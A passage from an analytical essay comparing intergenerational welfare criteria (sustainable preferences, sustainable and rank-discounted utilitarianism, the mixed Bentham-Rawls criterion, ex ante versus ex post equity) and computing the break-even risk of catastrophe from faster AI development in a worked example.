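Lauwers also proved that no such measure can be written down explicitly. The proof uses the members of any infinite list of generations to cut history into blocks, coloured alternately red and blue. A list is heavy if its red blocks have more than half the total weight, and light if they have less. Deleting the first generation on the list swaps the colours from then on, which turns a heavy list into a light one and vice versa. With an extra step for ties, this shows that every infinite list contains an infinite list of the opposite kind. Like Svensson's rankings, a classification with this property depends on the axiom of choice or a similar assumption.

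This is a minor problem for AI policy if welfare settles down on every path, as it does in the running example. For other streams, an analyst could use the highest level that welfare never falls noticeably below in the long run, which is 10 for (20, 10, 20, 10, …). This rule is explicit and still avoids both dictatorships, but the tail term ignores how often welfare is higher than this level.

### The acceptable risk in the running example

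The slow path has a rescaled discounted sum of 0.4 × 40 = 16 and a tail of 20. The successful fast path has 20 for both. The catastrophe has a discounted sum of 2 and, if missing generations count as 0, a tail of 0. The three scores are therefore 20 − 4α, 20 and 2α, and the break-even risk is

4α / (20 − 2α)

| Weight α on the discounted sum | Break-even risk | Break-even risk, late catastrophe |
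|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 28.6% |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Even with 90% of the weight on the far future, the acceptable risk is higher than the 1.3% at Stern's rate with no such weight. This is because a discount factor of 0.6 puts 40% of the discounted weight on the first generation, the only one that gains from speed.

The value of α means little unless we know how the analyst scaled the discounted sum. Without the factor 1 − β, the sum would be 2.5 times as large, and an α of 0.1 would give a break-even risk of 4.4% instead of 2.0%.

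### If humanity is certain to end

The tail term depends on AI risk only if humanity might otherwise last forever. With the background hazard of 2.5% per generation, every history eventually ends, so the tail is 0 on both paths. Only α times the discounted sum remains, and α cancels out when we compare the paths. The break-even risk is therefore 23.2%, the same as under discounted utilitarianism, whether α is 0.9 or 0.001. Even a constant hazard of one in a billion would reduce the tail to 0, which is a serious weakness in a criterion meant to protect the far future.

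Chichilnisky accepts that life on earth will end at some unknown date, but argues that sustainable preferences still approximate equal treatment over a long, finite future. The argument relies on a theorem about renewable resources such as forests. If a planner gives T generations equal weight, then as T grows, welfare under the best plan stays near the highest level that can last forever for more and more of the time. Welfare under the best plan for a sustainable preference, where one exists, approaches the same level. The argument is good for forests but does not carry over to a single gamble on extinction, where equal weights over forty generations give a break-even risk of 1.3%, far below the 10.5% that a sustainable preference gives when α is 0.5.

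An analyst could instead repair the criterion by changing the far-future term. One option is to put the extra weight on a fixed generation, such as the fortieth. Another is to calculate the tail as if the background hazard did not exist, since that hazard is the same on both paths. A third option, which Chichilnisky later proposed with Hammond and Stern, is to replace the tail with average welfare, weighting each generation by its chance of existing. The table includes the background hazard throughout.

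| Far-future term | Break-even risk, α = 0.5 | Break-even risk, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tail | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Expected welfare of generation 40 | 16.4% | 4.9% |
| Tail without the background hazard | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| Average weighted by chance of existing | 11.6% | 3.3% |

A fixed date is arbitrary, and a danger that arises only after it would not affect the far-future term. Leaving out the hazard gives most of the weight to people who will almost certainly never live. The weighted average seems the best of the three. It amounts to a discounted sum with a falling discount rate, so it is strictly still a dictatorship of the present, but the date after which nothing matters is much later. For these two paths, that date comes after 60 generations when α is 0.5, compared with three under the discounted sum alone.

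The original criterion works if the hazard falls quickly enough. If the hazard started at 2.5% and halved with each generation, humanity would have a 95% chance of lasting forever, and the break-even risk at an α of 0.5 would be 10.9%. Like Bostrom's argument for safety over speed, this result depends on humanity becoming very safe at some point.

### Rare catastrophes

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, applies the same idea to probability, with possible states of the world in place of generations. She objects that expected utility is "insensitive to small-probability events" when utility is bounded. If one lottery is strictly better than another, there is a threshold probability such that changing the outcomes of events less likely than the threshold cannot reverse the ranking. Any positive break-even risk is such a threshold.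 Under the benchmark, the fast path is better than the slow path if it carries no risk, and it remains better as long as its chance of catastrophe is below 22.2%.

Chichilnisky's axioms require continuity, sensitivity to rare events and sensitivity to likely ones. The criteria that satisfy them give weight w to expected utility and weight 1 − w to a term that depends only on events of vanishingly small probability.

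One way to apply this to AI is to suppose that the most remote possibilities all end in extinction on the fast path, while the slow path is safe. With the benchmark's scores, the fast path is worth w(50 − 45q) + 5(1 − w), against 40 for the slow path. If w is 0.9, the break-even risk falls to 13.6%. If w is below 0.78, the fast path is worth less than the slow path at any positive risk.

The extra penalty depends on whether a catastrophe is possible, not on how likely it is. If the slow path also has some remote chance of equally bad extinction, as any real policy would, the penalty applies to both paths and the break-even risk returns to 22.2%. The charge that expected utility is insensitive to rare disasters also seems overstated. It counts a 1% chance of disaster at 1% of the full loss, which can decide a close choice. A criterion that avoided the charge entirely would have to let even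 the most improbable disasters outweigh a clear advantage, and it is not obvious that we should want that.

Chichilnisky's practical example is an electricity company that wants high expected output and a low probability of a blackout. But the company could pursue both aims by maximizing expected utility with a fixed penalty for a blackout.

She also argues that the axioms explain the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, and expected utility can't explain both choices. An extra aversion to the 1% chance of nothing would explain them. This is some evidence about how people choose, but it doesn't show that governments should choose the same way, and a 1% chance is not vanishingly small.

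### A trial in a climate model

Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky (2017), in *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship*, applied the criterion in DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. The model has a finite horizon, so they replaced the tail with undiscounted welfare in the final period, which they give as the year 2200. They did not rescale the discounted sum.

| Criterion | Emissions cut in 2015 | Warming in 2105 | Warming in 2195 |
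|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, 1.5% a year | 16% | 2.69 °C | 3.47 °C |
| Equal weights | 25% | 2.40 °C | 2.36 °C |
| α of one in a billion | 18% | 2.71 °C | 3.27 °C |
| α of one in ten billion | 5% | 2.75 °C | 2.31 °C |
| α of one in a hundred billion | 100% | 1.04 °C | 0.94 °C |

The extra term makes no difference at ordinary weights. For example, giving the final period a weight of 1/60 produces the same policy as the discounted sum. But as α falls from one in ten billion to one in a hundred billion, the best policy changes from cutting 5% of emissions in 2015 to cutting all of them. The results also vary sharply over this range under a damage function proposed by Weitzman, in which 6 °C of warming halves output.

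When α is one in ten billion, emissions rise faster this century than under the discounted sum alone, then drop steeply around 2100. The generations in between lose out because the discounted sum gives most weight to early generations and the extra term gives weight to the last one. Botzen and colleagues see this as a possible reason to prefer equal weights.

At the smallest α, a lower discount rate also leads to a looser climate policy. Replacing 1.5% a year with Stern's 0.1% raises peak warming from 1.04 °C to 2.00 °C, because it makes the discounted sum larger relative to the final term. Rescaling the sum would largely avoid this.

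The most drastic results are hard to explain. When only the final period counts, output in 2195 is $322 trillion, compared with $815 trillion under equal weights. Yet equal weights lead to only about 1.4 °C more warming in that year, and under the model's standard damage function, 2.4 °C of warming reduces output by less than 2%. People near the end of the period would therefore seem to be better off under equal weights than under a policy meant to serve them alone. This makes the study weak evidence about how much caution concern for the far future requires.

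Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, object that an earlier version of the study by Botzen and colleagues uses the model's last period in place of the infinite future. Botzen and colleagues reply that no numerical model can include an infinite future, and that people making climate decisions have finite horizons anyway.

### What determines the weight on the far future

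Nothing in the axioms determines α. Chichilnisky notes that discounted utilitarianism leaves its discount factor open too, but a sustainable preference requires both choices.

Chichilnisky (2009), in *Avoiding Extinction*, proposes a way to calculate the weight on the far future. Suppose society maximises the discounted sum of welfare but requires welfare in the far future to be at least K. The shadow price of this requirement is the discounted welfare society gives up for each unit increase in K. Chichilnisky argues that imposing the requirement is equivalent to maximising a sustainable preference that uses this shadow price as the weight on the far future. For a species that might die out, the weight is the value of a small increase in its population at the point of extinction.

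Botzen and colleagues infer that the weight on the future should be very large for extreme climate change, but they could not derive a number. The proposal also replaces the choice of α with a choice of K, which amounts to choosing the acceptable risk. In the running example without the background hazard, requiring expected long-run welfare of at least 19.8 limits the risk to 1%, and requiring at least 19 limits it to 5%.

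### Why there may be no best plan

When there are many options, a sustainable preference may rank none of them highest. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Van Long (2009), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, note that this happens in many economic models. Suppose that every generation lives at 10, and that any one generation can drop to 5 to raise all later generations to 12. With a discount factor of 0.6, a discounted utilitarian would never invest, because the investing generation would count a loss of 5 against a gain of only 2 × 1.5 = 3. With α at 0.5, the permanent rise from 10 to 12 adds 1 to the far-future term whenever the investment happens, while the reduction in the discounted term shrinks the longer the investment is delayed. Investing one generation later is therefore always better, but never investing forgoes the far-future gain, so no option is best.

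| Generation that invests | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.60 |
| 2nd | 0.76 |
| 10th | 0.996 |
| None | 0 |

Each delay improves the plan, but delaying forever loses the whole gain, so there is no best plan. Plans are also inconsistent over time. If the first generation leaves the investment to the tenth, the tenth will face the same choice and prefer to leave it to a later generation, and if every generation does this, nobody invests.

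In Chichilnisky's renewable-resource model, a best plan exists only if the discount rate falls towards zero. A falling rate also matches some experiments, in which people discount by around 15% a year over up to five years, but by only about 2% a year over a century. In the example, if the discounted term gave successive generations weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it would be best for the sixth to invest. But if the sixth applied the same weights from its own date, it would want to leave the investment to the eleventh.

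In 2009 Chichilnisky proposed another condition, that a best plan exists if there is a limit on how much welfare or consumption can vary along a path. This condition does not seem to be enough. In the example above, welfare never changes by more than 7 between one generation and the next, or by more than 12 in total, yet there is no best plan.

In *Sustainable exploitation of a natural resource*, Figuières and Tidball (2012) propose choosing only among mixtures of the plan that is best under discounting and the plan that aims for the highest lasting level of welfare.

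Asheim and Ekeland instead ask what each generation would do if it knew that its successors would also choose for themselves. In their model, a generation may expect that if it runs down a resource, later ones will not restore it. Overuse would then also lower welfare in the far future, so the generation has a reason to conserve. This can lead to more conservation than discounted utilitarianism if the resource is unproductive, so that discounting would run it down. But if capital is productive and later generations will be richer, the outcome is the same as under discounting. Asheim and Ekeland find this attractive because it supports helping worse-off later generations but imposes no unlimited duty to save for richer ones.

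These difficulties matter less for a choice like the running example, which has only two paths, so one is always at least as good as the other. Delay also has a downside when the danger is extinction, because no later generation can undo extinction.

### Poor generations between now and the far future

Avoiding both dictatorships is a weak requirement, because any α strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies it. Suppose the fast path gave four generations 20 and every later generation 5. If α is above 0.88, the criterion ranks this permanent decline above the slow path.

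A lower α prevents that result, but it doesn't rule out a long period of poverty that eventually ends. Suppose the first four generations live at 20, everyone from the fifth to the thousandth lives at 5, and everyone after that lives at 20. This path has the same tail as the slow path, and its rescaled discounted sum is about 18, compared with 16 for the slow path. It therefore ranks higher at every α above 0, even though 996 generations live at 5 so that one can live at 20 instead of 10.

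Chichilnisky describes the axioms as having a "minimal logic" and does not claim they are the only reasonable ones. She meant them to permit trade-offs between the present and the future. But if the criterion weighs a generation only by when it lives, it cannot give a poor generation priority over a rich one.

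## Hybrid criteria that protect poorer future generations

Some criteria combine discounting with extra protection for badly off generations. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism discounts as usual when the future is richer than the present, but gives no weight to the present generation's welfare when the future is poorer. Rank-discounted utilitarianism gives the largest weight to the worst-off generation, whenever it lives. The mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion adds the welfare of the worst-off generation to a discounted sum. All of them can rule out a path that makes early generations rich and later ones poor. They are harder to apply to extinction, because it leaves no poor future generation to protect.

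### Dropping the present when the future is poorer

Geir Asheim and Tapan Mitra proposed sustainable discounted utilitarianism in 2010. It uses the rescaled discounted sum, in which the weights add up to 1 and a constant stream scores its own level. Let W be the score of a stream and W′ the score of the same stream without its first generation. Then

W = (1 − β)u₁ + βW′ if u₁ ≤ W′

W = W′ if u₁ > W′

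The first line is ordinary discounting. The second applies when the present generation is better off than the future, and gives the present no weight. W′ depends in turn on the score from the third generation onwards, so the analyst starts at a date after which welfare stays constant and works backwards.

Suppose the first four generations live at 10, 20, 5 and 15, and everyone after them also lives at 15. With β at 0.6, the calculation is:

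- From generation 4 onwards, welfare is constant, so the score is 15.
- Generation 3 lives at 5, which is below 15, so the score is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 11.
- Generation 2 lives at 20, which is above 11, so it drops out and the score stays at 11.
- Generation 1 lives at 10, which is below 11, so the final score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 11 = 10.6.

Ordinary discounting gives 12.76, because it counts generation 2. If generation 2 gave up 5 so that generation 3 could gain 1, the ordinary score would fall to 11.70, but the sustainable score would rise to 10.84.

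Dietz and Asheim (2012), in *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, explain that the sustainable score is never higher than the ordinary one, and that the two are equal if welfare never falls. The sustainable score also never falls as the starting date moves later. A stream's sustainable score therefore cannot exceed the level at which welfare finally settles, however rich its early generations are.

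In a standard growth model, discounted utilitarianism and sustainable discounted utilitarianism recommend the same path if capital is productive enough for the former to favour growth. If capital is less productive, following discounted utilitarianism runs it down and leaves later generations poorer, while sustainable discounted utilitarianism recommends the highest constant level of consumption.

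### The axiom behind the rule

The main axiom is called Hammond Equity for the Future. It applies when the present generation gives something up, all later generations gain equally, and the present generation is still better off than they are. The axiom requires the new stream to be at least as good as the old one. For example, (12, 6, 6, …) must be at least as good as (20, 5, 5, …). Discounted utilitarianism with a factor of 0.6 violates this, because it scores the first stream at 8.4 and the second at 11. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism ranks them as the axiom requires, with scores of 6 and 5.

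Dietz and Asheim argue that utilitarians and egalitarians should both welcome such a transfer, since it raises the undiscounted total and reduces inequality. The egalitarian half is sound, but the utilitarian half depends on how long humanity lasts. The present generation loses 8 in the example, so the total rises only if more than eight later generations gain 1 each. Under the background hazard, the expected number of later generations is 39, so if each gained only 0.1, the expected total would fall, but the transfer would still count as an improvement under the axiom.

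To satisfy the axiom, Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden give up Koopmans's postulate of Independent Present, except for streams in which welfare never falls. Whether a sacrifice is worthwhile can then depend on how well off later generations are. In Asheim's example, generation 1 drops from 5 to 0 so that generation 2 can rise from 5 to 15. This raises the sustainable score from 10.4 to 10.8 if all later generations live at 20, but lowers it from 5 to 3 if they live at 5, because generation 2 is then better off than its successors and its gain doesn't count.

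### Whether the weight changes too suddenly

The rule may look arbitrary near the point where it switches, because a small difference in welfare there has a large effect on the present generation's weight. If the future is worth 16, a present generation at 15.9 has a weight of 0.4, while one at 16.1 has no weight.

The score does not jump, however, because both lines of the formula give the same answer when u₁ equals W′. As the present generation's welfare rises from 15 to 16, the score rises from 15.6 to 16, and further increases leave it at 16. Similarly, crossing into a new tax bracket changes the rate on additional income but does not make the total tax owed jump.

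An analyst who still dislikes the change can make it gradual. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism is one of the sustainable recursive welfare functions defined by Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden. These functions all score a stream lower than its future if the present is worse off than that future, and the same as its future otherwise. Within these limits, the weight on the present can shrink smoothly to zero as the present catches up.

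This reply answers the complaint about suddenness, but the present generation still ends up with no weight. The streams (20, 16, 16, …) and (16, 16, 16, …) tie at 16, even though the first generation is better off in the first stream and nobody is worse off. This tie violates strong Pareto. The analyst could break such ties with the ordinary discounted sum, but the combined ranking would have no single score to average over risks.

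### Discounting by rank instead of date

Rank-discounted utilitarianism applies the discount factor after sorting generations from worst-off to best-off. The worst-off generation has a weight of 0.4, the next 0.24, the next 0.144 and so on. In the four-generation example, the sorted stream is 5, 10, 15, 15, and so on, which scores

0.4 × 5 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.36 × 15 = 9.8.

The generation at 20 has no weight, because infinitely many generations at 15 come before it.

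Zuber and Asheim (2012), in *Justifying social discounting*, present rank-discounted utilitarianism as a way to discount while treating all generations impartially. It gives the streams (5, 10, 20, 20, …) and (10, 5, 20, 20, …) the same score, 11.6. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism is not impartial in this sense and scores the second stream at 12.4. If welfare never falls over time, sorting generations from worst off to best off changes nothing, so the score equals the ordinary discounted one.

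The discount factor therefore measures aversion to inequality, not impatience. A society that is more averse to inequality uses a lower factor, so it discounts the future more heavily when later generations will be richer. Asheim and Zuber later showed that the criterion approaches a form of leximin as the factor approaches zero.

Impartiality causes a problem when infinitely many generations are poor. The criterion satisfies strong anonymity, which allows infinitely many generations to trade places. It therefore ranks a future where every second generation lives at 10 and the rest at 20 equal to one where only every thousandth generation lives at 10, since both contain infinitely many generations at each level. In *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, Lauwers (2011) questions whether strong anonymity suits an endless sequence of generations and proposes a modified criterion that requires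 only finite anonymity, which leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

### Adding the worst-off generation to the discounted sum

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long responded to the lack of a best plan under Chichilnisky's criterion by replacing its far-future term with the welfare of the worst-off generation. Their mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham and John Rawls, is

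(1 − θ) × discounted sum + θ × min(u₁, u₂, u₃, …)

where θ lies between 0 and 1.

They justify it by imagining an original position in which each party represents a family line. A family line is like one person, who may reasonably discount their own future, but it also consists of many people, and the worst-off among them have a special claim. The first half of this argument relies on comparing a succession of generations to a single life, which Roemer found unconvincing.

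The mixed criterion avoids maximin's tendency to keep a poor society poor. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long simulate an economy that lives off a renewable resource, with θ at 0.5. In one case, the resource starts at half the level that discounted utilitarianism would eventually maintain. Relative to consumption at that level, the first generation consumes 43% under discounted utilitarianism, close to 50% under the mixed criterion and a little under 60% under maximin. The resource never recovers under maximin, whereas under the mixed criterion it recovers while welfare stays constant for about 18 generations, after which welfare rises.

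If the resource starts at four times that eventual level, the mixed criterion lets early generations use some of it up. They are over 12% better off than under maximin, and generations in the long run are 7.5% better off than under discounted utilitarianism. More generally, Figuières, Long and Tidball (2016) prove in *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls’ Just Savings Principle* that the mixed criterion leaves a smaller gap between the richest and poorest generations than discounted utilitarianism does.

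But later planners may not keep to the plan. Depletion stops while the resource is still 80% above the level that discounted utilitarianism would maintain. By the paper's theorem, a planner who reapplied the criterion at that point would start depleting the resource again.

The mixed criterion also protects only the minimum level, no matter how many generations are near it. The table compares the slow path with four paths that make early generations rich and some later ones poor. All scores use a β of 0.6 and the rescaled sum, and the mixed criterion uses equal weights.

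| Path | Discounted | Sustainable or rank-discounted | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow path | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| 20 for one generation, then 11 forever | 14.6 | 11 | 12.8 |
| 20 for four generations, then 5 forever | 18.1 | 5 | 11.5 |
| 20 for four generations, 5 for one, then 20 forever | 19.2 | 14 | 12.1 |
| 20 for four generations, 5 for 996, then 20 forever | 18.1 | 5 | 11.5 |

All the hybrid criteria rank the slow path first, whereas discounted utilitarianism ranks it below the last three paths. The last row is the long period of poverty that every sustainable preference ranked above the slow path. Increasing the number of poor generations from 1 to 996 lowers the sustainable score from 14 to 5, but the mixed score only from 12.1 to 11.5, because once one generation has fallen to 5, others at that level affect the mixed score only through the discounted sum.

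### A test in a climate model

Dietz and Asheim tested sustainable discounted utilitarianism in the 2007 version of DICE. The standard model could not have shown a difference between this criterion and discounted utilitarianism, because the two agree when consumption never falls. Without climate damage, the model predicts that yearly consumption per person will rise from $6,667 in 2005 to more than $80,000 in 2205.

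The researchers therefore treated eight of the model's quantities as uncertain, including productivity growth, population and the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. They made extreme warming more likely than Nordhaus had. They also added to the damage function a term that grows with the seventh power of temperature. When this term is at its average strength, 5 °C of warming costs about 7% of output. When it is three standard deviations stronger, the same warming costs about 25%.

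Dietz and Asheim scored each simulated future separately and then averaged the scores. They could instead have averaged each generation's welfare across futures and applied the rule to the averages. The order makes no difference under discounted utilitarianism, but it matters under their rule if the future is richer than the present in some simulations and poorer in others. Averaging welfare first can make the future look richer than the present despite the simulations in which it is poorer. They add that different people will be born if the climate changes severely, so a future person has no expected welfare across outcomes.

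Scoring each possible future separately and then averaging the scores makes plans inconsistent over time. In one example, policy A keeps welfare at 1 forever. Policy B keeps it at 1 for three periods, after which it is 5 forever or 0 forever, with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.5, B initially scores 1.5 if things go well and 0 if they go badly. Its average of 0.75 is below A's score of 1, so A ranks higher. Two periods later, B's average is 1.5 and B ranks higher, although nobody has learned anything new. If the analyst averaged welfare across the two futures before scoring, B would score about 1.19 at the start and rank higher from the beginning.

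In the 1,000 simulations, consumption per person rarely falls from one decade to the next. The chance of a decline stays below 9% up to 2205 under every policy tested. Climate policy hardly affects this chance in the first century, partly because some declines come from falling productivity. In the following century, the chance rises significantly if emissions continue unchecked.

These rare declines greatly affect how much emission cuts are worth. The table gives the gain from limiting carbon dioxide to 560 or 420 parts per million, expressed as a permanent percentage increase in consumption. The discount rate is 2% a year and η is 2.

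| Limit | Criterion | Average gain | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 ppm | Sustainable | 4.70% | −0.13% to 0.72% |
| 560 ppm | Discounted | 0.20% | −0.14% to 0.67% |
| 420 ppm | Sustainable | 3.83% | −1.69% to 0.51% |
| 420 ppm | Discounted | −0.67% | −1.70% to 0.41% |

Society should pay more than 20 times as much for the looser limit under the sustainable criterion as under the other, and the stricter limit changes from a loss to a gain. But the percentiles are almost the same under both criteria, and the average gain under the sustainable criterion is above the 95th percentile. If that average is a simple mean over the simulations, the 50 largest gains from the looser limit must average at least 80%.

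The study is therefore good evidence that a small chance of a much poorer future can dominate the sustainable score, but the 4.7% figure is weakly supported because it depends on a few dozen simulations and on assumptions about extreme warming that nobody can check against data.

The gap between the criteria also widens as the discount rate rises, starting from nothing at a rate of zero. Both limits remain worthwhile under the sustainable criterion at rates up to 5% a year, but under discounted utilitarianism neither is worthwhile once the rate is high enough. Dietz and Asheim suggest that the sustainable criterion, with a rate well above zero, may protect future generations better than a near-zero rate, which can require large transfers to richer descendants. At a rate of 2%, however, the best policy under either criterion still lets yearly emissions grow for at least a century.

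### When the future is missing, not poor

In these simulations, climate policy affects how well people live but not whether anyone exists. To apply the hybrid criteria to the running example, the analyst must again decide how to treat missing generations.

Under sustainable discounted utilitarianism, the slow path scores 16 and the successful fast path scores 20. If missing generations count as 0, the catastrophe produces the welfare stream (5, 0, 0, …). The first generation is better off than later ones, so its welfare gets no weight and the score is 0. If the probability of catastrophe is q, the fast path's expected score is 20(1 − q), which equals the slow path's 16 when q is 20%.

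If the analyst leaves out missing generations, the doomed generation is the only one counted and the catastrophe scores 5. The expected score is 20 − 15q, and the break-even risk is 26.7%. Rank-discounted utilitarianism gives the same figures, because it gives each of the three outcomes the same score as this criterion does.

The mixed criterion with equal weights gives the slow path a score of 13, halfway between its discounted score of 16 and its minimum of 10. The successful fast path scores 20. If missing generations count as 0, the catastrophe has a discounted score of 2 and a minimum of 0, so it scores 1. The break-even risk of catastrophe is therefore 7/19, or 36.8%.

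| Criterion | Missing as 0 | Missing left out | Late catastrophe, missing as 0 | Late catastrophe, missing left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism | 22.2% | 26.7% | 28.6% | 80% |
| Sustainable or rank-discounted | 20% | 26.7% | 20% | 80% |
| Mixed, equal weights | 36.8% | 46.7% | 41.2% | 100% |

In the columns that leave missing generations out, the analyst rescales the discount weights to add up to 1 among the people who live. Discounted utilitarianism then becomes a weighted average, and the sustainable rule does not change it. When only one generation lives, there is no later generation that could be worse off, so the rule never applies.

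Even with missing generations counted as 0, the rule lowers the benchmark's 22.2% only to 20%. It removes the 2 points that the doomed generation contributed to the catastrophe's score. It does not change the slow path's score, because later generations on that path are richer than the first and the rule discounts them as usual.

The rule makes more difference if the danger on the fast path is permanent poverty, (20, 5, 5, …), instead of extinction. The highest acceptable risk is then 26.7% under the sustainable and rank-discounted criteria, compared with 44.4% under the benchmark, because those two criteria give no weight to the first generation's 20.

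These criteria were designed to protect people who will exist and may be poor. If the analyst leaves out generations that never exist, extinction after a generation at 15 is only slightly worse than the slow path, so the acceptable risk reaches 80%. Assigning those generations 0, as if they lived in the worst possible poverty, lowers the acceptable risk to 20%, but that choice needs a separate defence, as it did under maximin.

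The mixed criterion makes matters worse in this example because the poorest generation on the slow path is the first one, at 10, so extra concern for the worst-off favours speed. The same happens with the risk of permanent poverty, where the break-even risk rises to 58.3%. The result also depends on scaling. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long do not rescale the discounted sum, and without rescaling the 36.8% falls to 30.8%.

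The background hazard removes even the limited protection that counting missing generations as 0 provides. Every history then ends in an infinite run of 0s, so both paths score 0 under the sustainable and rank-discounted criteria and tie, as they did under maximin. Under the mixed criterion, the minimum is always 0, so only the discounted sum matters and the break-even risk is the ordinary 23.2% for any θ below 1. An analyst can avoid the tie by putting the hazard into the discount factor instead of scoring each history separately. With a factor of 0.585, the sustainable criterion's break-even risk is 20.8%.

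The discount rate affects the result far more than the choice between ordinary and sustainable discounting. If missing generations count as 0 and there is no background hazard, the sustainable criterion's break-even risk is (1 − β)/2, so raising the discount factor β from 0.6 to Stern's 0.975 lowers that risk from 20% to 1.25%. Dietz and Asheim's suggestion to combine their criterion with a substantial discount rate may suit a danger that makes later people poor, but when the danger is extinction, it keeps most of the benchmark's tolerance for risk.

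## Fairness before and after the risk is resolved

Dietz and Asheim's rule, like any criterion that gives extra weight to the worse off, can give different results depending on whether the analyst averages across possible futures before or after applying it. An analyst who averages first is checking whether generations have equally good prospects before anyone knows how the risk will turn out, which economists call ex ante equity. Applying the rule to each future and then averaging checks for ex post equity, meaning that generations actually live equally well once the risk is resolved.

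### A coin toss between two generations

Suppose a coin toss decides how well two generations live. The table gives the welfare of the first and second generation under three policies.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | (20, 5) | (5, 20) |
| B | (20, 20) | (5, 5) |
| C | (12, 12) | (12, 12) |

Under both A and B, each generation has an even chance of 20 or 5, so its expected outcome is 12.5. The two policies are equally fair ex ante, because every generation has the same prospects under both. B is fairer ex post, because A always leaves one generation at 20 and the other at 5, whereas B always leaves them equal. But someone mainly concerned with avoiding a common catastrophe would choose A, since B has a 50% chance of leaving both generations at 5.

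A plain sum of welfare treats A and B as equally good, because the expected total is 25 for both.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

In 1955, Harsanyi proved that two reasonable requirements rule out a concern about inequality. One is that society ranks policies by the expected value of some score for the final outcome. The other is the ex ante Pareto principle, under which a policy is better if everyone's expected welfare is higher, and equally good if everyone's expected welfare is the same. If both hold, the score must be a weighted sum of individual welfare levels.

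Policy A illustrates why. Each generation expects 12.5 under A, so by the Pareto principle A must be as good as giving both generations 12.5 for certain. If society treats the generations alike, (20, 5) and (5, 20) have the same score, so A's expected score equals that score too. Therefore (20, 5) must be as good as (12.5, 12.5), and inequality makes no difference.

Diamond objected in 1967 that this leaves out the fairness of giving people a chance. Simply awarding 20 to the first generation and 5 to the second would produce a final distribution just as unequal as A's, so a score based on final outcomes would be the same for both. But the coin toss in A seems fairer. Diamond's view leads to ex ante egalitarianism, which keeps the Pareto principle and applies the concern for inequality to people's expected welfare.

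The argument for the coin toss seems to apply again after the coin has landed. If equal chances are fairer, society should toss a second coin before handing over the prize, and then a third. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that later decisions can depend on the past, so society need not give the loser another chance after a fair one.

Broome argued that welfare can include the fairness of a lottery. Somebody who loses a fair coin toss is better off in one respect than somebody who never had a chance, so their welfare levels differ and the sum can rank the toss higher. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, similarly assumes that the welfare figures already include everything relevant about how an outcome came about. Broome and the economist Peter Hammond also proposed including the concern for inequality in the measure of welfare. Fleurbaey finds this elegant but notes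 that nobody has worked out exactly how to do it.

### The equally distributed equivalent

Policy C shows what can go wrong with each approach. We can give priority to the worse off by taking the square root of welfare, so that an increase from 5 to 10 counts for more than one from 15 to 20. We can apply the square root to each generation's expected welfare, or apply it to actual welfare under each outcome of the coin toss and then average the results.

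The last column of the table uses the equally distributed equivalent, which is the welfare level that would be exactly as good as the actual outcome if everyone had it. For (20, 5), the average square root is (4.47 + 2.24)/2 = 3.35, and squaring this gives 11.25. Because of the inequality, this outcome is only as good as everyone having 11.25, even though its average is 12.5.

| Policy | Root of expected welfare | Expected average root | Expected equally distributed equivalent |
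|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.54 | 3.35 | 11.25 |
| B | 3.54 | 3.35 | 12.5 |
| C | 3.46 | 3.46 | 12 |

A scores higher than C in the first column. But using the same square roots, both of A's possible outcomes score lower than (12, 12), so society would choose a policy that it is certain to regret. In Fleurbaey's climate example, climate change will benefit either the high latitudes or the low ones at the expense of the other, and either result would be much worse than no change. If nobody's expected welfare falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless.

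The second column, the usual form of ex post egalitarianism, has a different fault. It ranks C above B, although everyone expects more under B and nobody can end up worse off than anybody else. The square root is meant to express a dislike of inequality, but here it makes society more averse to risk than its members are.

Fleurbaey proves that avoiding both faults leads to the third column. His theorem requires that:

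- a policy is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good however the risk turns out;
- when everyone shares the same fate in every outcome, a policy is better if everyone's expected welfare is higher;
- when there is no risk, a policy is better if everyone is better off.

The proof replaces each possible outcome with its equally distributed equivalent. The first requirement implies that this does not change how good the policy is. Everyone now faces the same risk, so the second requirement lets us rank policies by expected welfare, which is the expected value of the equivalents. The theorem does not determine how much society should dislike inequality. The plain average meets all three requirements, and so does the expected minimum used earlier with maximin. Fleurbaey gives the expected minimum as an example in an earlier draft.

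But the third column ranks C above A because of ex post fairness, even though both generations have higher expected welfare under A.

Fleurbaey defends this by asking what people would want if they knew how the coin would land. Under A, the generation that was going to lose would then prefer C, and the other would not. They agree on A only because neither knows which of them will lose, but society already knows that one of them will end up at 5. Fleurbaey gives priority to the loser's informed preferences. He concedes that someone who believes the world is indeterministic would not call people ignorant before the toss, but replies that people who know the outcome still know more.

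This is a convincing reason to reject A, but it does not apply when only some people take the risk, and the criterion has a problem in those cases. Suppose the second generation has a welfare of 12.5 whatever happens, while the first can exchange a certain 12.5 for an even chance of 20.5 or 5.5. The gamble raises the first generation's expected welfare to 13 and affects nobody else, but it lowers the expected equally distributed equivalent from 12.5 to 12.45.

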